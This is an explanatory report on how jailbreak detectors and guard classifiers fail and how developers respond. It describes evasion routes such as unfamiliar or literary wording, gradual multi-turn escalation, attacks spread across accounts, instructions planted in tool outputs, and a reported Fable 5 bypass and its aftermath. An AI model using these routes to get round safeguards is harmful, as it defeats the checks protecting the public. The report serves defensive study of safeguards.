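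Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this decline in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Retraining the detector every week on new requests, using its own classifications as labels, cut the false negative rate from 4% to 0.3% with the false positive rate held at 0.1%. This worked as well as retraining on labels from people. Most new jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones that the detector labeled them correctly and learned from what had changed. The method fails on a completely new attack, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label.

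To find such attacks, the researchers built a second system that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, combines the jailbreak with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, this system missed 4.1% of attacks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some new attacks that the detector missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, since it raises too many false alarms for automatic retraining.

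The data are old, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. The rise to 5.5% therefore reflects ordinary changes in the jailbreaks people were using. Someone trying to evade this detector could probably have found its weaknesses much sooner.

Developers can't test a detector on attacks that nobody has invented, but they can test it on a known type that they left out of its training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, a 2025 paper, describes training a detector on every type of jailbreak except one, testing it on the missing type, and repeating this for each type. These tests may overestimate how well the detector would catch a new type, because known types often have features in common.

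### Unfamiliar wording

A restaurant might train a program to flag messages in which customers mention allergies, using examples such as "I'm allergic to nuts". Then a customer writes, "The last time I ate satay, I spent the night in hospital." A waiter would recognise the warning, but the program may miss it because the message contains none of the usual words.

Guard models make similar mistakes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Every guard was less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell by 57.2 percentage points on the new prompts, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5.

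The researchers suspect that Qwen3Guard had learned patterns specific to the public collections. That is plausible, but the new prompts were also harder because they relied on context to convey the harm, whereas the public ones mostly stated it openly. The drop therefore reflects both novelty and difficulty, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

A change of style can be enough to defeat a safeguard. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article republished by The Spokesman-Review, reports that researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by writing their requests in literary language. The article is mainly about the models' own refusals, and their failure here is a case of mismatched generalisation. A classifier trained mostly on plain prose could fail for the same reason.

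### Content that only the model can interpret

An office might have a doorman who checks incoming letters and a receptionist who answers them. The doorman reads only English, while the receptionist also reads Polish. If the doorman lets through any letter in which he finds nothing wrong, he lets through every letter in Polish. He could stop all the letters he can't read, but then the office would lose its Polish customers.

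A small classifier may fail to recognize harmful prompts sent to a more capable model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows mathematically that language models can be constructed for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also shows that judging whether an output is harmful can be infeasible for any efficient filter. A filter with enough computing power might succeed, but a filter is only practical if it needs much less computing power than the model.

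The researchers built these models to prove that the problem can exist, so the result does not show that Claude or ChatGPT has it. The proof also assumes that the filter can't read the model's internals. A probe can, so the proof doesn't rule out one detecting what a text filter can't. This is a good reason to use probes, although Google's probes still missed more than a third of rewritten cyberattack requests.

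### Harm spread over innocent steps

Suppose a company's chatbot must not reveal who has won the staff award. An employee asks which department the winner works in, then how long the winner has been with the company, then whether the winner cycles to work. None of the answers names anyone, but together they may leave only one candidate. A detector that scores each message separately will not block any of them.

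*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) lists gradual escalation among the ways to exploit ambiguity. The user refers back to the model's earlier replies and moves towards the forbidden subject a little at a time.

An exchange classifier can catch some of these attacks because it reads the whole conversation, but training one on every dangerous combination of questions is hard. If 50 ordinary questions each reveal something about the award, there are 19,600 ways to choose three of them and more than two million ways to choose five. Many of those combinations reveal too little to matter, so blocking them all would produce a lot of false positives.

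An attacker can also spread the steps over several conversations, accounts or companies. A company may be able to connect its own conversations by reviewing its logs, but it can't see another company's logs. Researchers have less evidence about this gap than about unfamiliar wording, partly because many studies test only single messages. Piet and colleagues, for instance, left out attacks that take several turns.

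### Instructions that arrive through a tool

An AI agent that reads emails, documents and calendars takes in text that its user did not write. If a manager asks a human assistant to summarise the notes on a noticeboard, and one reads "Please water the plants on Friday", the assistant knows to summarise that note, not act on it. An AI agent receives the manager's request and the note as text in the same context, and may treat the note as an instruction to follow.

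An attacker can also plant instructions where the agent will read them, which is called indirect prompt injection. The user is then a victim who doesn't intend to misuse the model. The detection problem is similar, though, because a guard trained on chat now has to classify business records.

In June 2026, Dingeto and Leeney of the software company StackOne tested four open-source guards on 133 tool outputs containing attacks and 110 harmless ones. Meta's PromptGuard 2 detected none of the attacks, WildGuard detected 1.5%, and Llama Guard 3 did no better than WildGuard. ProtectAI's guard flagged a larger share of the harmless outputs (13.6%) than of the attacks (9.8%).

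These results are poor, but Llama Guard was built to recognise harmful content, and most of the attacks contained none. A typical one was a note in a customer's file saying that account summaries should go to a different address, which is neither toxic nor obviously dangerous. The results are harder to excuse for PromptGuard 2, which Meta designed to detect prompt injection, although Dingeto and Leeney deliberately avoided the overt commands that such guards usually look for.

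They also trained their own guard on 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless examples. It detected 99.2% of the same 133 attacks, which came from four business applications absent from its training, and flagged none of the 110 harmless outputs. When they left one type of attack out of training, the guard still caught between 82% and 89% of that type. It caught 85.5% and 90.0% of the attacks written by two AI models that had written none of its training attacks.

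Training on the right channel thus mattered far more than training on every type of attack. But Dingeto and Leeney acknowledge that the guard partly relies on phrases and web addresses that recur across the attacks. An attacker who knew this could try to avoid them.

Guards sometimes work in a new setting. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) used five types of jailbreak to test guards on AI agents that plan physical actions. Every guard substantially reduced how often attacks led to hazardous actions. These jailbreaks may look more like the attacks in chat data than a note in a customer's file does, which could explain the better result.

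### Why adaptive attackers are harder to stop

An adaptive attacker can use each response to choose the next attempt, while a fixed list of attacks is written in advance. Guessing a number between 1 and 1,000 shows how much feedback can help. Someone who has to write down ten guesses in advance has a 1% chance of including the number, but someone who hears "higher" or "lower" after each guess can always find it within ten. A block usually reveals less than "higher" or "lower", but it still helps the attacker decide what to try next.

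A developer can retrain a classifier until it blocks all 1,000 attacks on a list when retested, yet leave the underlying weakness in place, perhaps because the classifier has learned features peculiar to that list. An adaptive attacker starts again with the retrained classifier and looks for attacks it still misses.

Dingeto and Leeney tried to measure how much adapting helps an attacker. Across 96 scenarios without a guard, letting the attacker retry raised its success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt. Letting it learn from feedback added another 8.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval for that gain ran from −4 to 21 points, so the true effect could be zero. Feedback had limited room to help because most successful attacks in their main test worked on the first attempt.

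The test of the new guard replayed attacks that had worked without it, and the success rate on three models fell from 86–88% to 10–11%. The attacker had no chance to rewrite an attack after the guard blocked it, so these figures don't show how well the guard would stop someone who kept changing their attacks to get past it.

AISI showed in February 2026 that automated search can defeat leading classifiers. In November it published a case study on how the choice of attacks in a test can make a monitor look more reliable than it is.

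### Does every set of guardrails have a gap?

Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, argued in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026 that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt can bypass them. His argument extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

The proof uses the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true of some of them.

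Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If n is 1,000,000 and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, a program of about 10,020 bits would print a prompt that supposedly requires more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof.

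It follows that the checker cannot verify some true statements about forbidden prompts. But these statements are about program length, not whether a prompt is harmful, so they don't support Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. By his own definitions, x is in the set of prompts that the policy blocks, and a classifier can block x without any information about the shortest program that prints it.

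The theorem also has a simple counterexample, a filter that blocks every prompt. It is a finite guardrail, and no prompt can bypass it. Such a filter is useless, but the theorem does not require a guardrail to allow the harmless requests that a useful one must allow. A convincing proof would need to show that no filter can allow those requests and still stop all the harmful ones.

Vassilev extends the theorem to real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a list could in principle include every harmful one. He points out that nobody has the resources to check every possible prompt. This is true and important for testing, but it doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

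His conclusion may well be right in practice. The best evidence is that, by December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The theorem adds little to that evidence and doesn't prove that a production system must have a gap.

### Unsafe regions in three small classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in particular classifiers without attacking them. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, using the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and examined only the final layer of each. That layer scores a text as a linear probe does.

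The researchers collected the activations that 10,000 harmful texts produced and drew a box around them. If activation i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ inside the box, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant, then the lowest raw score anywhere in the box is

b + the sum over i of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

If even this score is above the threshold, the classifier would flag every point in the box, so one short calculation covers infinitely many points.

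A box can also contain points that no text produces. Suppose two harmful texts have activations (1, 4) and (4, 1), both weights are 1, and b is −4. Each text gets a raw score of 1, or a probability of about 73%. The box around them also contains the point (1, 1), which gets a raw score of −2, or about 12%. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier catches both texts, but the box fails the test because (1, 1) is below the threshold, even if no text produces that point.

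All three classifiers failed, both with a single box and with several smaller ones. The researchers could not turn the unsafe points back into text, so the calculation alone doesn't show that an attacker could reach them. But some of the 10,000 harmful texts scored far below the thresholds. Any box that includes one of those texts must fail, so the single-box result adds little beyond the fact that the classifiers had missed known examples.

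The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the harmful activations and estimated what share of them each classifier would flag. They made this estimate at the threshold that best balanced false positives and false negatives, and again at one low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts in a small test.

| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Lowest score of a known harmful text | Estimated share flagged, balanced threshold | Estimated share flagged, lower threshold |
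|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 80% | 80% (same threshold) |

BERT's estimated detection rate of 100% does not guarantee that it would catch every real harmful text, because at least one known harmful text scored only 0.070, below the lower threshold of 0.13. The lower threshold also increased the number of harmless texts that BERT flagged from 6 to 59 out of 100.

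Kezins and colleagues show that a classifier can catch all 100 harmful texts in a test and still miss others in a larger collection. Their results don't show that production systems have similar gaps, since they didn't test a commercial classifier. They studied toxic language, which is a different problem from weapons or cyberattacks, and their calculation covers only one layer of one classifier, whereas Anthropic combines a probe with a separate language model.

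### Raising the cost of an attack

Even if every system has a gap, attackers still have to find it, and Vassilev's proof does not show them how. He thinks defenders should aim to make the search take more resources than attackers have. NIST describes a programme of constant red-teaming, regular updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

Fixing jailbreaks quickly can make attacks much less worthwhile, even when it doesn't make the next jailbreak any harder to find. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, finding a jailbreak costs c / p on average. At $2 an attempt and a success rate of one in 1,000, that is $2,000. If the jailbreak works for 100 days, it costs the attacker $20 per day of use. If the developer fixes the weakness after five days, it costs $400 per day.

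Detecting repeated probing makes attacks even harder. Suppose the service blocks 90% of failed attempts and closes an account after 20 blocks. An attacker would get about 22 attempts per account and need roughly 45 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. The rule must also avoid closing innocent users' accounts. If the service blocked one in 29 of a chemist's harmless conversations, as in Anthropic's 2025 test, the chemist would reach 20 blocks after about 580 conversations. A weekly limit on blocks would be fairer to the chemist, but a patient attacker could stay below it.

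There is reasonable evidence that developers can make attacks take more effort. It includes AISI's fortyfold comparison and the days Trajectory Labs spent adapting its attack to Fable 5's updated safeguards. Davies describes AISI working with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its classifiers, to find and report attacks and help fix the weaknesses they exploit.

The evidence that companies can spot attackers in ordinary traffic is weaker. According to The Spokesman-Review, Anthropic's monitoring detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers, but only after they had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. Experts told the newspaper that companies have to watch an enormous amount of activity and are reluctant to ban legitimate users.

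A developer can repair a weakness only after learning about it, so some people keep their jailbreaks secret. Others share them, which lets many people use a jailbreak that one person found. Vassilev warns that a weakness found in one company's system may soon be exploited in another's. Even a quick repair comes too late if the attacker needed only one answer and already has it.

Developers may also choose to leave a weakness open. LayerX, a security company, told Anthropic about one that could let people use Claude to attack computer networks, and it was still open weeks later. Closing it might also have stopped companies from testing their own defences.

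Attackers can avoid most of these costs by using a different model. Making one model ten times as expensive to jailbreak has no effect on someone who can already do the same job with a less protected one. FAR.AI estimates, for example, that a universal cyber jailbreak costs far less to find for Grok 4.5 than for Fable 5. With an open-weight model, an attacker may not need a jailbreak. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the security company Alice, told the newspaper that removing an open model's safeguards had been very complicated a year earlier and could now be done from a phone.

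Switching to a weaker model sets an attacker back when that model can't do the job. For instance, an attacker who uses a model like Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos 5 loses most of the ability to build exploits. Strong safeguards are therefore most useful on the most capable models, and only until a less protected model catches up, which may take just a few months in cybersecurity.

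## What happens when a detector is bypassed after release

A developer can repair a weakness quickly only if it hears about the weakness and agrees that it is serious. In June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a weakness in the model was, and the model went offline for almost three weeks.

### From release to suspension

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* reported the broader claim that none of the hackers who tried to bypass the safeguards had succeeded. Anthropic's system card was more cautious and included AISI's jailbreak for single requests and the Firefox exploit that Trajectory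 Labs obtained. A narrow bypass after release should therefore not have surprised its readers.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The researchers had found that ordinary-looking coding requests could lead Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

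Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security threat. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter that put both models under export controls.

The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the controls as the government's first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

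### How serious the bypass was

The government was worried about the model underneath Fable 5. Officials told Axios that they did not regard other models as national security threats, because none surpassed Mythos's level. Amazon's report suggested that people could reach some abilities at that level through a publicly available product. One official said that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so the government could check that its own defences were ready.

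A source familiar with the government's thinking also criticised Anthropic, saying it had dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the weakness or paused access. Some caution was reasonable, because the warning came from a major investor in Anthropic with little obvious reason to exaggerate, and officials had no established way to tell a minor jailbreak from the first sign of a universal one. But a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

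Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic therefore considered the tasks routine defensive work that Fable 5's classifiers were set to block only as part of the safety margin.

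Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security and a former government cybersecurity adviser, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that she found the bypass simple but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the repair may show an attacker where the flaw is. Defenders need the same help, and Moussouris argued that any attempt to stop the model from giving it would only make the model worse for defence.

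About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". That seems wrong about the underlying model, since Mythos 5 produced working exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Firefox test. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, it fairly describes what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable 5.

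That comparison, however, covers only Amazon's report, and Axios does not say what the other five companies told officials. Amazon's researchers also gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities, according to Moussouris. A weaker model's success on the same code doesn't show whether the bypass could have let Fable 5 find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. That question mattered more for national security, and answering it would have required a test on much harder code.

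The dispute also had a political side. Kahn writes that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and suggested that Anthropic's decision to involve her might have contributed to the controls.

### What a 99% block rate measures

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the report. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had said in 2025 that its engineers could often adjust classifiers within one to ten days. The 18 days in this case included the government's review, so they don't show how long the repair took.

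Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It also reports that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from those tests. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the export controls, so its praise for the old safeguards is striking if Anthropic has summarised it correctly. The praise is still compatible with the bypass, because safeguards can be very strong overall and have a gap.

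The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about. If half of all successful attacks on the old classifier had used this technique, blocking 99% of those would cut the total by about half, and by less once attackers switched to other techniques. Anthropic did not report how well the new classifier blocked other techniques, or versions of this one that an attacker had adapted to the new classifier.

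FAR.AI's July test covered many more techniques and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But it counted only attacks that worked on most requests in an area, so a bypass as narrow as the one Amazon reported could have gone unrecorded.

The repair also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic said the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but not how much more often. A small rise can affect many people. If users sent 10 million harmless coding requests a day, an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate would block another 10,000 of them. Moussouris had warned about this problem, and she was at least partly right. A developer that reports a block rate after a repair should also report the change in false positives, because a classifier could stop the technique by blocking every coding request.

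### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe the severity of a jailbreak. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones.

Raters score a jailbreak on four axes. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and *breadth* is how many targets or kinds of attack it works for. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

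The rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic intends the levels to be roughly exponential, with each several times as serious as the one below. Adding suits such a scale because the scores work like logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. If each point stood for a threefold increase in danger, a jailbreak that scored two points higher than another for breadth and one point higher for ease would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as dangerous.

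Under the draft, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new has a capability gain of zero and gets CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. If the scores were simply added together, it could still rate highly for being easy and well known.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The technique would have scored zero for breadth if it worked only on that vulnerability. But the provisional level is a minimum, and raters may raise it when the output is serious enough by itself. Anthropic gives the example of a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software.

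If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell again, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model has done the same thing as in the earlier case, but attackers gain no capability because every scanner already detects the flaw. At the other end of the scale, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) cites Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

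Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass would also score CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same. Measuring severity against existing tools makes sense, but that comparison was also Anthropic's main defence in June, and the government would probably have disputed the capability-gain score. A shared scale would narrow the disagreement to that score but wouldn't resolve it.

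If raters' baseline includes what poorly protected models can do, they will rate a jailbreak of a well-protected model as less severe whenever a poorly protected one catches up in capability. Grok 4.5 appears to be poorly protected against cyber misuse, since FAR.AI found that discovering a universal cyber jailbreak for it took few resources. The lower severity rating may accurately reflect the added risk, but it weakens the case for repairing the better-protected model.

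### The industry version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, later released version 1.0 of its own framework. The table compares that framework with Anthropic's draft, using the description in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
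|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | From 0, nothing beyond existing tools, to 4, expert-level output or a significant speed-up for experts | From 0, nothing beyond existing tools, to 3, about what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | From 0, one action or target, to 3, at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of use | Higher if the attacker needs less effort and less skill with language models | From 0, a skilled person must steer it, to 3, a novice can run an automated attack |
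| Ease of discovery | From 0, months of specialist work or a confidential report, to full marks for a public technique | From 0, great expense or special access, to 3, anyone can look it up |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The Forum groups the first two scores as severity and the last two as likelihood. It also changed the standard for the top capability-gain score. Anthropic's draft reserves that score for output that would help an expert, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. The Forum's standard is easier to measure because testers can run the same tasks on both. It also connects the rating to the jailbreak tax, so a jailbreak that gets past every classifier but makes the model much less accurate should score lower.

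In the Forum's version, the capability gain score limits the final rating in both directions. Without a limit, a jailbreak that scored 0 for capability gain and 3 on everything else would have 9 points out of 12. One that scored 3 for capability gain and 1 on everything else would have only 6, even though it is more worrying. The Forum adds that developers should still address a zero-scoring jailbreak through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

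The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the ratings before then. Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. The approach also resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software. In response to the July draft, Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argued that the AI labs had come to the same conclusion as people who manage software vulnerabilities did years ago.

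A jailbreak's rating needs a date and a record of the configuration that testers attacked. A developer can change a classifier overnight, and the same jailbreak may then work less often or stop working. Software flaws are easier to rate in this respect, because a given version of a program stays the same.

CNAS proposed a different set of axes in June. One of them, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out with tools. Neither industry framework scores depth separately, but in AISI's results on Fable 5, single answers were much easier to get than complete tasks.

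### Getting a report to someone who will act on it

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release and has contacts at others, but he says it still has little influence. The companies listen, then dispute how severe the finding is and decide for themselves when, if ever, to update their safeguards.

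Anthropic dealt with part of this problem after the June case. It opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids, it promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as the severity is confirmed. Gleave's objection still applies if Anthropic itself confirms the severity.

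The developers who replied in WIRED addressed FAR.AI's test results but not its criticism of how companies handle reports. Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. An Anthropic spokesperson credited the company's good result to sustained investment in its safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond. Shah's point is fair, since the leaderboard counts universal jailbreaks without rating the harm each could do. His reply is also an example of the disagreement Gleave describes, in which the developer and whoever found the jailbreak differ about its severity and no third party can decide between them.

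CNAS proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports of bypasses, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on other companies' models. The agencies would then rate the severity and decide how much to make public. The response could range from a patch to limiting access to people with verified identities to a complete suspension. In June, such a process could have independently checked whether weaker models did the same as Fable 5.

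Anthropic has since committed to telling the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and sharing repaired safeguards for independent testing. This falls short of what CNAS proposed because the company still decides which jailbreaks are significant. A central collection of working jailbreaks would also be risky because a leak could expose weaknesses in several companies' models at once.

### Retraining on a few examples

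A report may contain only a few conversations that bypassed the classifier, while training one normally takes many thousands of examples. Anthropic has not described how it trained the June classifier, but the rewriting method from its 2025 research suits this problem because it can turn each reported conversation into many variants. The classifier may learn to block anything resembling the reported conversations if its training data lacks similar harmless requests. In the Amazon case, that would include a lot of ordinary programming.

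The retest should include variants that differ from those in the training data. Suppose a report contains five conversations, and the developer makes 200 variants of each. It trains the classifier on variants of the first four and keeps the fifth set for testing. If the classifier catches 99% of new variants of the first four but only 70% of the fifth set, the 70% figure better predicts how it will perform when an attacker changes the approach.

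Retraining can also reopen an old gap, so developers should rerun earlier attacks. This matters most when they loosen a classifier. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Most of the newly allowed requests were presumably harmless, but only a retest with known attacks could show whether some harmful ones were also getting through.

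### Looking for bypasses that nobody reports

People who find a jailbreak and want to use it won't report it, so developers have to look for signs of it in stored conversations. Anthropic has used offline classifiers for this since 2025. After fixing a classifier, a developer can also run it over old conversations to see whether anyone had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic set a 30-day limit on stored prompts for Fable 5, so this works only if someone reports the jailbreak soon enough.

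Customers who keep no data with Anthropic are harder to protect in this way. In September the company introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). A monitor can flag an exchange as it happens, but it will be less help with a technique that nobody recognises until weeks later if the conversations no longer exist.

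Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months. The report also covers only selected cases, and it can't include misuse that Anthropic didn't notice.

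### Fable 5.1

Developers have another reason to repeat their tests when they release a new model. In September 2026, Anthropic's reviewers and Franco's automated attacks found weaknesses in Fable 5.1. Franco's attacks included subjects outside cybersecurity, such as emotional abuse, which Fable's specialised classifiers do not cover, so a better cyber classifier would not have stopped all of them.

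The looser cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Less than three months earlier, the government had restricted Fable 5 after a report that it could be led to do much the same thing. If Amazon's technique were retested on Fable 5.1, finding an ordinary flaw would therefore no longer count as a safeguard failure, but writing an exploit for it still would.
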